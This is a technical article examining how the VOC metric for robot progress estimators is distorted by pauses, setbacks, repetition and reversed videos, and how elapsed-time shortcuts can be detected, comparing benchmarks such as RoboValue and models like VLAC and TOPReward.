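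The choice of training videos had little effect. Agents rewarded by a VLM trained only on videos of MetaWorld's robot arm reached success rates of 1.00, 0.87 and 0.53 on the three *Catrap* levels, at least as high as in the main experiment. Maksyuta and colleagues interpret this as generalisation. Agents could also be getting much of the reward by avoiding aimless back-and-forth movement, which helps in a puzzle game even if the VLM can't identify the goal.

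A high VOC wasn't necessary for this purpose either. A VLM trained on videos of other Game Boy games had a correlation of only 0.31 on expert play of level 2, but agents that learned from its rewards completed the level every time.

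## What happens to the score when a demonstration pauses, goes backwards or repeats itself?

VOC treats the order of the frames as the correct order of progress. This is right only if true progress rises from every frame to the next. For a video whose frames have true progress *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the assumption is

*p*₁ < *p*₂ < … < *p*ₙ

so that each frame has exactly one place in the order. A pause breaks the assumption because several frames share the same progress. A setback breaks it because a later frame shows less progress than an earlier one.

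An estimator that always outputs true progress has a VOC equal to the rank correlation between true progress and time. This correlation is 1 if the demonstration always moves forward and lower if it pauses, goes backwards or repeats itself. In those cases, an estimator can score higher only by departing from the true order of progress. A clock baseline scores 1 on every demonstration.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, but drops it on the way and has to fetch it after it rolls away. Over ten frames, true progress is 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 25, 15, 50, 75 and 100%. The ranks of these values are 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 5, 3, 8, 9 and 10. Their squared differences from the frame numbers add up to 26, so an estimator that outputs true progress scores 1 − 156/990 = 0.84.

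The table compares it with a clock baseline and with an estimator that misses the accident and stays at 40% until the robot has the cup again.

| Estimator | VOC | Rank correlation with true progress |
|---|---|---|
| Reports true progress | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Misses the drop and stays at 40% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Clock baseline | 1.00 | 0.84 |

VOC ranks the three estimators in exactly the wrong order. Wang and colleagues likewise object that VOC "can penalize correctly predicted decreases" when a robot makes a mistake.

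### Pauses

During a pause, a truthful estimator repeats the same value. If the pause lasts *m* of the video's *n* frames, those *m* frames share their average rank. This lowers the sum of squares of the ranks from (*n*³ − *n*)/12 by (*m*³ − *m*)/12. The sum of products in the correlation falls by the same amount, because the shared rank equals the average frame number within the pause. If progress rises everywhere else, the result is

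ρ = √(1 − (*m*³ − *m*)/(*n*³ − *n*))

The timing of a pause doesn't affect the score. If the robot is idle for half of a 30-frame video, the truthful estimator scores 0.94. Because the formula cubes the length of each pause, one long pause lowers the score much more than several short ones of the same total length. Two separate pauses that each take up a quarter of a long video lower the score only to 0.98.

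These losses are modest, but tiny changes in the predictions can remove them or make them much larger. Suppose the estimates for the 15 idle frames all lie between 50.00% and 50.14%, and the other 15 frames are in the right order.

| Estimates during the pause | VOC |
|---|---|
| Rise by 0.01 points per frame | 1.00 |
| Stay constant | 0.94 |
| Vary at random, without ties | 0.88 on average |
| Fall by 0.01 points per frame | 0.75 |

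All four sets of predictions are the same for practical purposes. A robot rewarded with the changes in the estimate would receive almost the same rewards from each. Yet their scores range from 0.75 to 1, and the highest score belongs to the estimator whose predictions rise slightly while nothing happens. Estimators trained on normalised time may well drift upwards in this way, since their training labels keep rising during pauses.

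Recordings often include idle time at both ends. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, annotators marked the stages of each task from start to completion. These stages cover 1,283,781 of the 1,692,390 frames. Much of the remaining 24% or so comes from before the robot began or after it finished. Even if 24% of a video were idle time in a single block, the truthful estimator would still score 0.99. Wang and colleagues avoid this drop in score by scoring only the frames between the start and end of the task.

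Zhai and colleagues assume that progress is positively correlated with time, but acknowledge that static scenes violate this assumption. To handle pauses in VLAC's training data, they sample frames about 0.2 seconds apart and compare the pixels of each training pair. If the difference is below 1%, they keep the pair but change its label to zero progress.

This correction is sensible for a robot that stands still, but it doesn't help when the robot moves without making progress. In a recording from *Grana* (2026), which presents a method for training progress estimators on long tasks, a robot has completed six of nine subtasks and must insert a screw, but loses it. It picks up a drill, brings it to the empty hole, puts the drill back and reaches for the screw again. This takes 571 frames, or 19 seconds, during which progress on the insertion stays at zero. The arms are moving for much of that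 time, so a filter that looks for static images would miss most of the stall.

The whole subtask takes 1,116 frames. Because 571 of them have the same true progress, an accurate estimator can score at most 0.93 on the subtask, however progress changes in the other frames.

A pixel filter can also make the opposite mistake and treat real progress as a pause. When a robot pushes a plug in the last millimetre, the image may change by less than 1%, although this could be the most important moment of the task. The filter also applies only to training labels. Zhai and colleagues still calculate VOC by comparing VLAC's predictions with time, so a model that has learned to predict zero progress during a pause gets a slightly lower score.

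### Setbacks

Setbacks cost more than pauses of the same length. The simplest case to calculate is a stretch of *m* frames in which the true order of progress is exactly the reverse of the order in time. In ten frames, progress might be 10, 20, 30, 70, 60, 50, 40, 80, 90 and 100%. The robot gains 40 points quickly, loses 30 of them slowly and then recovers. The squared differences between ranks and frame numbers within the reversed stretch add up to (*m*³ − *m*)/3, so the truthful estimator scores

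ρ = 1 − 2(*m*³ − *m*)/(*n*³ − *n*)

For the ten frames above, *m* is 4 and the score is 0.88. The next table shows the results of both formulas for a 30-frame video, along with Kendall's tau for the reversed stretch.

| Frames affected, of 30 | Pause (rho) | Reversal (rho) | Reversal (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| 9 | 0.987 | 0.947 | 0.834 |
| 15 | 0.936 | 0.751 | 0.517 |
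| 21 | 0.811 | 0.315 | 0.034 |
| 27 | 0.521 | −0.458 | −0.614 |

If the reversal takes up 10% of a long video, the truthful estimator's score falls by 0.002. With tau, the drop is proportional to the square of the reversal's length instead of the cube, so the score falls by 0.02, ten times as much.

In many real setbacks, an object falls, the work is lost at once, and the robot does it again. Suppose the first attempt and the repeat take equally long and together make up a fraction *f* of a long video. An accurate progress estimator then scores about 1 − *f*³/2, which is 0.9995 for *f* = 0.1. If the robot loses everything when it has almost finished the task and starts again, *f* is close to 1 and the score is about 0.5, although the task ends in success.

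VOC therefore penalises an estimator heavily for correctly reporting a large setback, yet a small setback hardly affects the score. If one estimator detects every brief slip and another detects none, the second would score higher, but perhaps by only 0.002, which is far less than the uncertainty in an average over 20 videos.

The same arithmetic makes VOC less useful for finding poor recordings. Even with a flawless estimator, a video in which the robot spends a tenth of its time undoing its work would score 0.998, so someone sorting videos by score would not pick it out for inspection.

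#### Evidence from cloth folding

In *UR-VC*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such reversals occur in real demonstrations, using 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding a garment. In one recording, the robot smooths the cloth, but then its grip slips and the wrinkles return. Normalised time keeps rising even while the wrinkles return.

The method corrects normalised time by comparing recordings. For each frame, it finds the most similar image in every other recording, discards matches that aren't similar enough, and averages the normalised times of the rest. If a garment with the same wrinkles usually appears about 35% of the way through, the corrected label is about 0.35, even if this robot only reached that state at the halfway point. The search covers only frames within 0.3 of the original normalised time, so the correction can't exceed 0.3.

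For 13.4% of frames, the corrected progress was more than 0.02 lower about 1.7 seconds later, yet the corrected curves had a correlation of 0.98 with normalised time.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a high correlation is expected, because their limit keeps each correction local. Averaging also raises the correlation, because the times of even meaningless matches would be scattered on both sides of the original time and would average out close to it. But the formula for reversals suggests that the correlation could be this high without the limit. If 13.4% of a video formed a single reversed stretch, the truthful score would still be 0.995, and higher if the reversals were spread over several short stretches.

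If the corrected curves are roughly right, an accurate estimator would score about 0.98 on these recordings and a clock baseline would score 1. Despite their similar scores, the two could have substantially different effects in training, because the clock baseline would reward the robot at every one of those frames, including when the cloth slips.

The 13.4% is an estimate, since Zhao and colleagues had no measurements of true progress to compare it with. They acknowledge that similar images can come from different stages of a task, in which case the method averages times from those different stages. An arm that briefly hides the cloth could also produce poor matches and a false dip.

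Zhao and colleagues also used the corrected labels to train a policy. They marked the 20% of frames with the largest gains as good examples, and later instructed the robot to act as in those examples. It succeeded in 142 of 180 trials, compared with 131 for a policy trained on the same recordings without the marks. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because they didn't train a policy with marks based on uncorrected time. Such marks would have been of little use, because they would have gone to the shortest recordings, in which normalised time rises fastest.

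#### A better correlation with worse judgement

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that an estimator can follow time more closely and still be worse at recognising failure. Its system, FLORA, tracks how the gripper and objects move, and searches for a short program that estimates progress from these movements. FLORA needs only five successful demonstrations of a task. One search criterion is the Spearman correlation between the program's output and normalised time.

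As a check, they replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same movements with the same criteria, and tested both on simulated tasks. On new successful recordings, the network's correlation with time was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the program. They then mixed successful attempts with partly successful and random ones, and compared each estimator's ranking of the attempts with the simulator's. The network's rank correlation was only 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program.

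Xu and colleagues call the 0.99 correlation "deceptive". The network had learned only from successful demonstrations, and it could score well on new ones just by producing a rising curve. The correlation with time did not test whether the curve would fall when it should.

### Repeated motions and identical views

Repetition causes a different problem because it can make progress hard to see in the images. When a robot wipes a table, each stroke may remove some dirt, so true progress can rise throughout and an accurate estimator would score 1. But the arm passes through the same positions on every stroke, and a frame from the second stroke may look just like one from the fifth.

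Ma and colleagues name two tasks, wiping and stirring, as difficult cases for VOC. As an extreme case, suppose a long video consists of *k* identical cycles and the estimator receives the frames in random order. Each image shows the position within a cycle but not which cycle it belongs to. The best strategy is to rank the frames by their position within the cycle, which gives a rho of 1/*k*, or 0.5 for two cycles and 0.2 for five. Real strokes are never quite identical, and the remaining dirt may reveal the order, but a low score on a wiping video may still reflect the task more than the estimator.

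For stirring, the definition of true progress is unclear. If the recipe says to stir until the sauce is smooth, progress depends on how smooth the sauce is, but if it says to stir for two minutes, elapsed time is the correct measure and a clock baseline is a perfect estimator.

Researchers who compare videos of human actions encountered this problem before VOC existed. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* warns that frames may repeat because someone performs the action slowly or because the motion is periodic. A later study, *Representation Learning via Global Temporal Alignment and Cycle-Consistency* (2021), calculated tau for only 13 kinds of action in a standard collection, leaving out guitar strumming and rope jumping because the measure assumes little or no repetition. Evaluators of robot videos could also leave out repetitive tasks, but many household jobs consist largely of repeated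 motions.

Identical views also occur in tasks that aren't periodic. When a robot packs six eggs into a carton that the camera can't see into, an estimator needs memory to distinguish the view after the first egg from the view after the fifth.

Liu and colleagues test an estimator's memory with a score called Memory-VOC. They calculate it as they do VOC, but on long recordings in which similar views recur at different stages, and they give each estimator the history it normally receives. They caution that a high score doesn't prove that an estimator uses its memory, because progress in these recordings still rises with time. A clock baseline would therefore also score 1 on these recordings.

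VLAC's pixel filter could mislabel progress in such tasks. As Zhai and colleagues write the rule, it applies to any two frames of a recording, however far apart. If the view is nearly the same after the first egg and after the fifth, the filter labels the pair as zero progress, although the robot has packed four eggs in between.

#### An experiment with mirrored videos

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethink Before You Execute*, tested what a model learns from time labels when every view occurs twice. They had built a small progress estimator to help a robot decide when to discard its planned actions and replan. Trained on normalised time, it worked well on ordinary tasks.

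The experiment used demonstrations of a robot fetching drinks, with a reversed copy attached to the end of each. In the resulting videos, the robot does the task and then appears to undo it. An image that occurs at normalised time 0.2 occurs again at 0.8, so the same image has two different labels, which always add up to 1. A model that relied only on the current image would minimise its training error by predicting 0.5 for every frame.

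The estimator also received the current step number and had a memory of earlier frames, so it could have fitted every label perfectly by counting steps. But its predictions had no clear structure and didn't correlate with the labels. Ye and colleagues conclude that time labels are valid only if the scene at each moment is distinguishable from the scene at every other moment. For periodic tasks, they suggest dividing the video into phases and labelling each from 0 to 1, or using labels based on what has been achieved, but they haven't tried either.

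They also take the failure as evidence that their estimator relies on images rather than on counting. The experiment supports this only weakly. In an ordinary video, the images and the step number lead to the same label, so the estimator can use either or both. Its failure to learn from the step number when the images were contradictory doesn't show that it ignores the step number when the two agree. The result also comes from only one network and one task.

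In the mirrored videos, true progress rises for the first half and falls for the second, so its correlation with time is 0. An accurate estimator would therefore get a VOC no better than random guessing, while a baseline that outputs only the elapsed time would score 1.

### Necessary retreats and alternative orders

Some tasks require a robot to go backwards. Xu and colleagues give the example of a peg that jams on its way into a hole, so the robot has to pull it partway out, correct the angle and try again. FLORA's reward is negative during the withdrawal, and they warn that this discourages the robot from making the right move. They also prove that their reward doesn't change which behaviour is best overall, so the penalty should slow down learning without making the withdrawal a mistake.

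Whether a withdrawal should count as a setback is debatable. Suppose the peg must go in 10 mm and the robot moves it 1 mm per step. After six steps, the peg jams. The robot needs two steps to pull it back to 4 mm, one to correct the angle, and six to push it all the way in.

If progress means the depth of the peg, it falls during the withdrawal, and an accurate estimator would score 0.91 on this video. If progress is measured by the work that remains, it falls earlier, when the robot discovers the jam. Four steps seem to remain just before the discovery, and nine remain just after it. Every step from then on brings the robot closer to the end, including the two steps backwards. An accurate estimate would therefore fall once, at the jam, and rise during the withdrawal, which would score 0.88.

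Ma and colleagues claim that the values in an expert demonstration rise with time "by construction". In this example, that is true in hindsight, because the whole video takes 15 steps and each step leaves one fewer. But a value function normally has to predict the future from what is known so far, and nobody looking at the peg at 5 mm could have known that it would jam. To predict the ten steps that actually remained, an estimator would have had to predict the jam. So even if progress is measured by remaining work, an expert demonstration is only certain to move forward if nothing unexpected happens.

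A search such as FLORA's can build into the estimator the assumption that demonstrations always move forward. If one of the five demonstrations included a jam, a program that correctly reported the withdrawal as a loss of depth would have a lower correlation with time. The search would then be more likely to select a program that missed the withdrawal.

A related difficulty is that the steps of some tasks can be done in several valid orders. Xu and colleagues mention a table whose four legs can be attached in any of 24 orders. This doesn't violate the assumption behind VOC within a single video, because an estimator that counts the attached legs can report 25, 50, 75 and 100% whichever leg comes first.

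An estimator trained only on demonstrations that follow the same order may learn that the rear left leg marks the end of the job, because that leg always went on last. If another expert starts with that leg, the estimate could jump to nearly 100% and stay there. The resulting low VOC would make the demonstration look poor. The same estimator could score 1 on videos in the familiar order, so the test would not reveal the problem.

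Liu and colleagues therefore compare the estimated gain for the same subtask in recordings that follow different valid orders. They point out that consistent gains aren't necessarily correct, and the correct gain for a subtask may sometimes depend on the circumstances. But large differences would show that the estimator has memorised one order.

### How much does this matter on clean videos?

The best defence of VOC is that it depends only on the order of frames, so uneven speed doesn't lower an accurate estimator's score. Liu and colleagues also note that progress and time usually increase together in successful recordings. VOC's assumption that they always do is therefore nearly true for many tasks.

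The formulas support this defence for short, clean demonstrations. If a robot opens a drawer in a 30-frame video, with three idle frames at the start and three at the end, the truthful estimator scores 0.999. Pauses can't explain a score of 0.3 on videos like this, and an estimator that scores 0.8 almost certainly tracks progress on the task better than one that scores 0.3, provided that neither is just tracking elapsed time.

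The defence is weaker for the demonstrations that researchers most want to improve on. Ma and colleagues describe the recordings in their weighting experiment as successful but possibly sub-optimal. If those recordings contain fumbles and repeated attempts, some of the shortfall in VOC may come from the estimator scoring them correctly.

The assumption also matters more as scores rise. When GVL's median on two-armed tasks was 0.12, it made little difference whether an accurate estimator would have scored 0.95 or 1. Now that averages exceed 0.9, that difference can determine which estimator ranks higher. Suppose one video in ten includes an accident like the dropped cup, on which an accurate estimator would score 0.84, and the other nine always move forward. An accurate estimator would average 0.984. An estimator that averaged 0.99 would rank higher, but only by getting the order of progress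 wrong in at least some of the videos with accidents.

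## Can an estimator score well by tracking elapsed time alone?

An estimator that tracks only elapsed time gets a perfect VOC on every video if it receives the frames in order. Liu and colleagues ran this clock baseline on their benchmark, RoboValue, alongside the models they were testing.

RoboValue covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, such as hanging mugs on a rack or making toast. Fifteen are in a simulator and 20 are in the real world. Its 2,792 test recordings include expert demonstrations, mistakes, attempts to recover from them, and long tasks in which similar views recur. The evaluation presents frames in order, so at each moment an estimator can use the current image and as much of the earlier video as it normally takes in, but no later frames.

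The table shows four reference predictors, with all scores multiplied by 100. Cycle-VOC is computed on each recording played forwards and then backwards, and Memory-VOC on the recordings in which similar views recur.

| Reference predictor | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress calculated from human annotations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A steadily rising line (clock baseline) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
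| The same value for every frame | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random numbers | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 |

Only Cycle-VOC distinguishes the clock, which tracks elapsed time alone, from annotated progress. The clock also scored 100 on RoboValue's measure of how smoothly estimates change, while no model scored above 31 in the standard setting. Smooth estimates are therefore not evidence that an estimator is using the images.

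### Frame counting in earlier research

Video researchers encountered this problem before VOC existed. *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (De Boer, van Gemert and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that estimate from the video so far how much of an activity is complete. The test videos were short clips of activities such as diving, and recordings of people making breakfast and of gall bladder operations.

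The frame-counting baseline ignores the images. For frame 200 of a new video, it predicts the average progress that the training videos had reached at frame 200. The trained methods did not beat it on the activity clips or the breakfast videos. On the surgery videos, two methods did slightly better than counting, probably because the visible instruments indicate the stage of the operation.

De Boer and colleagues also replaced every frame with random noise. Networks with memory did about as well as frame counting, since the number of frames so far was the only information they had. On the activity clips and the breakfast videos, most methods did at least as well with noise as with the real images.

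The methods could use images when the images clearly showed progress. On artificial videos of a progress bar that filled at varying speeds, frame counting was off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and every trained method did better.

These comparisons used the mean absolute error, which penalizes a frame counter more than VOC does. A frame counter has no information about how long the video will last. If most training videos last a minute, it predicts about 50% after 30 seconds, even in a two-minute video where the true progress is 25%. This error doesn't affect VOC, because the predictions still put every frame in the right order.

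The noise test would also work for robot videos. If an estimator's VOC stays high when every image is noise, its score on real videos is weak evidence that it can judge progress.

### Playing a video backwards

Another test is to reverse the video. The robot then appears to undo the task, so an accurate estimate should fall while playback time still increases.

Zhai and colleagues call their version value-reversed-order correlation (VROC). They reverse the whole recording, run VLAC on it and check whether the estimates fall. A score of 1 means the estimates fall throughout, and −1 means they rise throughout.

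VLAC compares pairs of images and adds up the estimated changes, so it has no direct access to elapsed time. For VLAC, the reversed video exposes a bias towards reporting progress. A critic that always outputs a gain produces a rising curve whether the video is played forwards or backwards, which gives a VOC of 1 and a VROC of −1. The image-blind critic described earlier, which mostly reports gains, would typically have a VROC below −0.9.

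A bias towards reporting losses has the opposite effect. Given a worked example, the smaller VLAC model scored −0.04 forwards and 0.81 backwards on RoboNet, where many movements are random. Such a bias could explain the gap, because it would cancel real gains when the video plays forwards and add to the losses when it plays backwards. A high VROC alone is therefore no better evidence than a high VOC alone.

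Zhai and colleagues combine the two scores in their harmonic mean, which they call VOC-F1:

VOC-F1 = 2 · VOC · VROC / (VOC + VROC)

The harmonic mean works well when both scores are positive. An estimator that scores 0.90 forwards and 0.10 backwards gets only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.50. But correlations can be negative, and then the harmonic mean no longer makes sense.

| Case | VOC | VROC | Ordinary average | VOC-F1 |
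|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC on RT-1, with a worked example | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| VLAC trained without first-person videos, on EgoDex | 0.58 | −0.41 | 0.09 | −2.80 |
| Invented example | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.05 | 6.00 |
| Clock baseline | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | undefined |

The EgoDex row uses published scores for videos of people's hands. Its VOC-F1 is −2.80, although a correlation must lie between −1 and 1. The invented example gets 6, even though its estimates mostly rise in a reversed video. For an estimator that tracks only elapsed time, the formula divides by zero. The ordinary average avoids these problems, but publishing the forward and reversed scores separately is better still.

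Zhai and colleagues also report the negative rate, the share of comparisons in which VLAC outputs a loss of progress. This rate can help identify poor recordings. On RoboFAC, a collection of successful and failed attempts, VLAC with a worked example output a loss in 20% of comparisons for successes and 35% for failures. But the negative rate can't reveal that an estimator tracks only elapsed time. Such an estimator never outputs a loss, so it gets a perfect 0% on expert videos.

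*RoboBrain 2.5* reports forward and reverse VOC separately. On one set of videos, GPT-5.2 scored 90.0 forwards and 15.9 backwards, while a version of RoboBrain scored 87.4 and 87.5. GPT-5.2 would have looked better on the forward scores alone. An estimator that tracked only elapsed time would have scored −100 backwards, so GPT-5.2 was apparently using the images to some extent, but not enough to follow the reversal reliably.

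### Forwards and backwards in one video

A reversed video on its own begins with the finished task, so an estimator that treats the first frame as 0% will score the finished task as 0%. Liu and colleagues avoid this by joining the forward and reversed videos.

Suppose a recording has five frames. For Cycle-VOC, the estimator receives frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 as one video and keeps its history when the direction changes. The first five estimates should rise and the last five should fall, with frame 5 counted in both halves. Cycle-VOC is the average of the two halves' Spearman correlations, and a half with constant estimates scores 0.

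The clock outputs 1 to 9, so it scores 1 on the first half, −1 on the second and 0 overall. An estimator that tracks progress correctly but never lowers its estimate would stay at 100% after the turning point and score 0.5.

The next table shows results from RoboValue's standard setting, without demonstrations of the test tasks. Liu and colleagues call the correlation for the second half VROC. It differs from Zhai and colleagues' measure because the estimator has already received the forward video. They don't list it for each model, but it equals (2 × Cycle-VOC) − VOC.

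| Estimator | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Backward half (calculated) | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 94 | 89.8 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 94.2 | 83.4 | 73 | 90.5 |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 | −43 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84 | 52.2 |
| Robometer-4B | 86.1 | 89.4 | 93 | 2.4 |
| RoboReward-8B | 83.4 | 43.0 | 3 | 81.8 |
| RynnValue-4B | 73.2 | 81.7 | 90 | −23.9 |
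| LIV | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8 | 1.5 |

Flora-Rewarder is an open model from Nvidia and has nothing to do with Xu and colleagues' FLORA.

TOPReward-32B has nearly the same VOC as Gemini 4 Argon, but its estimates tended to keep rising when the video ran backwards. Chen, Harrison and colleagues write that TOPReward's output is "not explained by time index alone". Their evidence is about whether the output depends on the instruction. In one test, they paired the complete videos of 20 tasks with all 20 instructions and scaled the scores to sum to 1 for each video and each instruction. With the 8B model, matching pairs averaged 0.42, compared with 0.15 for Robometer and 0.05 expected by chance.

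Like their other instruction test, this one used only complete videos, so it can't show why the score rises during a video. RoboValue's reversal suggests that much of the rise comes from the growing length of the input, even though Liu and colleagues removed the written timestamps that Qwen3-VL normally receives with a video.

However, TOPReward does not track elapsed time alone. If it did, its score for the backward half would be −100 in every setting, but it was −43 with the standard robots and about +15 with different ones.

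TOPReward's question also makes this test harder. It is whether the video shows a robot completing the task, and a video that continues past the turning point still shows the task being completed, so "True" remains a defensible answer. This could explain why the estimates don't fall, but not why they tend to rise. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were instructed to lower the estimate if completed work was undone, which may account for some of their advantage over TOPReward.

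Liang and colleagues report that most evaluated models follow elapsed time when it diverges from the state of the task. The results of RoboValue's reversal test are more favourable. Of the 17 estimators tested without demonstrations, only the two versions of TOPReward had a negative backward half. But reversing a video is only one way to make time and progress diverge, and it may be one of the easier ones to detect.

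#### How RoboValue weights the scores

In RoboValue's overall score for progress tracking, plain VOC counts for 10%, Memory-VOC for 40% and the backward half for 50%. An estimator that tracks only elapsed time therefore scores 10 + 40 − 50 = 0, the same as a constant output and about the same as random numbers. The weights have a large effect on the ranking. When results are averaged over the standard setting, different robots and different surroundings, TOPReward-32B ranks third of 17 on VOC but eleventh on the overall score.

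The weights give a higher score to an estimator that never lowers its estimate but is otherwise perfect. It gets 10 + 40 + 0 = 50, more than 11 of the 17 estimators achieved. RoboReward comes fairly close to this pattern, scoring above 80 on both VOC and Memory-VOC and near zero on the backward half. A robot that learned from such an estimator would get no penalty for undoing its work.

### What can a reversed video miss?

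LIV scores 8.33 on both VOC and Cycle-VOC, and its two scores also match with different robots and in different surroundings. LIV evaluates one image at a time, so a frame gets the same value whether the video is running forwards or backwards. The values in the second half are therefore those of the first half in reverse order, and both halves have the same correlation. For any estimator that evaluates each frame separately, Cycle-VOC equals VOC and adds no information.

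Reversing the recording therefore doesn't rule out the visual shortcuts described earlier, such as sorting frames by brightness. If the room gets darker during a recording, it gets brighter when the recording runs backwards, so an estimator that relies on brightness passes in both directions.

Some reversed videos are also physically impossible. In one RoboValue task, the robot throws bottles into a dustbin, and in reverse the bottles leap out. An estimator's training data may contain nothing like this, so a low score could come from unfamiliar images rather than from tracking time. An estimator could also score well by learning to lower its estimate whenever objects move unnaturally, without measuring how far the task has advanced.

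Robometer's training included rewound videos, and RynnValue's included shuffled frames and negative time differences. Both score at least 90 in the backward half, higher than their forward scores. They have clearly learned to respond when a video runs backwards, but because the test resembles their training, the result is weaker evidence of how they respond to setbacks in videos played forwards.

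For some actions, the expected answer is doubtful. A video of a finger pressing a button looks much the same in reverse. If a robot presses a button five times and the video then runs backwards, an observer could reasonably count ten presses, and Cycle-VOC would penalise an estimator that did the same.

### Remembering what has happened

RoboValue includes Memory-VOC for actions such as button presses. In one of its simulated tasks, two cards show how many times the robot must press each of two red buttons. The scene looks almost the same after each press, so an estimator has to remember the earlier presses.

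*ProgressCompass* (2026) describes what happens when an estimator can't track elapsed time. In one example, a robot presses a button eight times and the estimator gives nearly the same value after each press, although true progress rises each time. When the experimenters supplied the missing context, the errors of all five models tested fell by about four fifths, and their estimates were in nearly perfect order. The models had apparently detected the presses but couldn't identify which press was which.

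On RoboValue, Robometer scores 2.4 on Memory-VOC, little better than random numbers. An estimator that tracked only elapsed time would score 100, so Robometer is unlikely to rely on elapsed time. Its high VOC must come mainly from the images, which stop being informative when the views repeat.

A high Memory-VOC is harder to interpret, because an estimator that raised its output with every extra second and made a few errors would also score about 90, as TOPReward-32B and GPT-6.1 Sol do. GPT-6.1 Sol can't be relying only on elapsed time, because it scores 94 on the backward half, but TOPReward-32B scores −43 there, so elapsed time could still explain much of its Memory-VOC. The number cards don't help interpret a high Memory-VOC, because they change the correct percentage after two presses but not the order of the estimates.

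The way an estimator samples the video affects both what it can remember and how well it can track elapsed time. Robometer and RynnValue always receive eight frames spread over the video so far. The number of frames therefore doesn't reveal how much time has passed, but a short press can easily fall between them. TOPReward receives about two frames per second, so it misses less, but its input grows as time passes. Flora-Rewarder receives up to 64 frames and does well on both Memory-VOC and the backward half.

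Seeing more frames does not ensure that an estimator scores well. RoboFAC, a model trained to explain robot failures, receives about one frame per second and scores −25 on Memory-VOC. Liu and colleagues conclude that an estimator must also retain what the earlier frames showed, such as an object the robot has already put away.

### Shuffling or history?

GVL's shuffling also removes information about elapsed time, but it hides what happened before each frame as well. If eight button presses look identical, shuffling limits rho to about 0.13, by the earlier rule for repeated cycles. With ordered frames, an estimator that counts the presses can score close to 1, but so can one that tracks only elapsed time.

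Shuffling therefore works well for tasks whose stages look different, such as folding a shirt, but poorly when the robot repeats an action, hides objects from the camera or returns to an earlier position. Cycle-VOC has an advantage in those cases because the estimator keeps its history, provided that the reversed action looks as if the robot is undoing its work.

Neither test is satisfactory for repeated presses. A simple alternative would be to repeat a frame between two presses to create a long pause. An estimator that counts presses should stay at the same value during the pause, while one that tracks only elapsed time would keep rising. The size of the rise, rather than a rank correlation, would show how strongly the estimator depends on time.

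### Which tests exclude which shortcuts?

The table shows the scores four idealised estimators would get on expert videos that always move forward. Each view occurs only once, except in the Memory-VOC column.

| What the estimator uses | VOC, ordered frames | VOC, shuffled frames | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the input or length of the input | 1 | 0 on average | 0 | 1 |
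| Steadily changing brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The state of the task in the current image | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low |
| The state of the task and its history | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either shuffling the frames or measuring Cycle-VOC is enough to rule out an estimator that tracks only elapsed time. High scores on both Cycle-VOC and Memory-VOC also rule out an estimator that interprets only the current image, so GPT-6.1 Sol's results are much more convincing than its VOC of 98.5 alone.

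An estimator that tracks steady changes in brightness passes all four tests, so ruling this out requires a different kind of control. One option is to change the instruction. RoboValue checks whether the estimated gain over a video is larger with the correct instruction than with any of several wrong ones. The clock scores 0 because its gain is always the same, and so would an estimator that used only brightness. But a model could pass this test and still sort the frames by brightness when the instruction is correct, so testing the background alone, as suggested earlier, would be more direct.

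Excluding the clock does not guarantee that the most accurate estimator scores highest. In the earlier example of the dropped cup, Cycle-VOC moves the clock from first place to last, but it still ranks the estimator that missed the drop above the one that reports true progress. Real mistakes were also harder to recognise than reversed videos. Robometer scored 93 in the backward half, but its estimates fell during only 49–57% of the failures annotators marked.

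## What does scoring against annotated progress show that frame order does not?

To test whether an estimator detects a dropped bottle, an evaluator has to know when the bottle fell, which frame numbers don't show. Several research groups have therefore asked people to mark task stages, mistakes, or the moments when a robot tries again. These labels can produce a reference curve that falls as well as rises.

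### From labels to a curve

Wang and colleagues built such curves for ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 robot recordings they presented in October 2026. In one task, the robot centres a parcel, flips it to expose the label, pushes it away and returns to its starting pose. In the other, it takes a medicine bottle from a bin, turns it to show its QR code to a camera, puts it in a basket and resets its arms and body.

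Annotators marked where each stage begins and ends. Each stage has a fixed share of the total progress, based on how long it takes in training recordings without mistakes. If scanning the bottle covers 20% to 60%, the progress curve rises in a straight line from 20% when scanning begins to 60% when it ends, whether that takes three seconds or ten. If a parcel is already centred, the first stage isn't needed, so the curve starts above zero.

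Annotators also marked mistakes, such as empty grasps and dropped objects. During a mistake the curve falls by β per frame, and afterwards it rises by α⁺ per frame:

β = min(α, *v*/*L*)

α⁺ = (*B* − (*v* − β*L*)) / (*d* − *c*)

Here α is the rise per frame before the mistake, *v* is the progress when the mistake begins, and *L* is the mistake's length in frames. The mistake ends at frame *c*, and the stage ends at frame *d* with progress *B*. The curve therefore never falls faster than it rose before the mistake, and it never drops below zero.

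Suppose scanning takes 100 frames and the curve rises from 20% to 60% over them, or 0.4 percentage points per frame. After 50 frames, at 40%, the robot makes a mistake that lasts 20 frames, and the curve falls by 8 points to 32%. It then has 30 frames left to reach 60%, so it rises by 0.93 points per frame.

An estimator's score is the Spearman correlation between its predictions and this curve, averaged over recordings. If a recording has no marked mistakes, the curve rises with every frame, so the ranks of its values match the frame numbers and the score equals VOC. The two scores can differ only when the curve falls.

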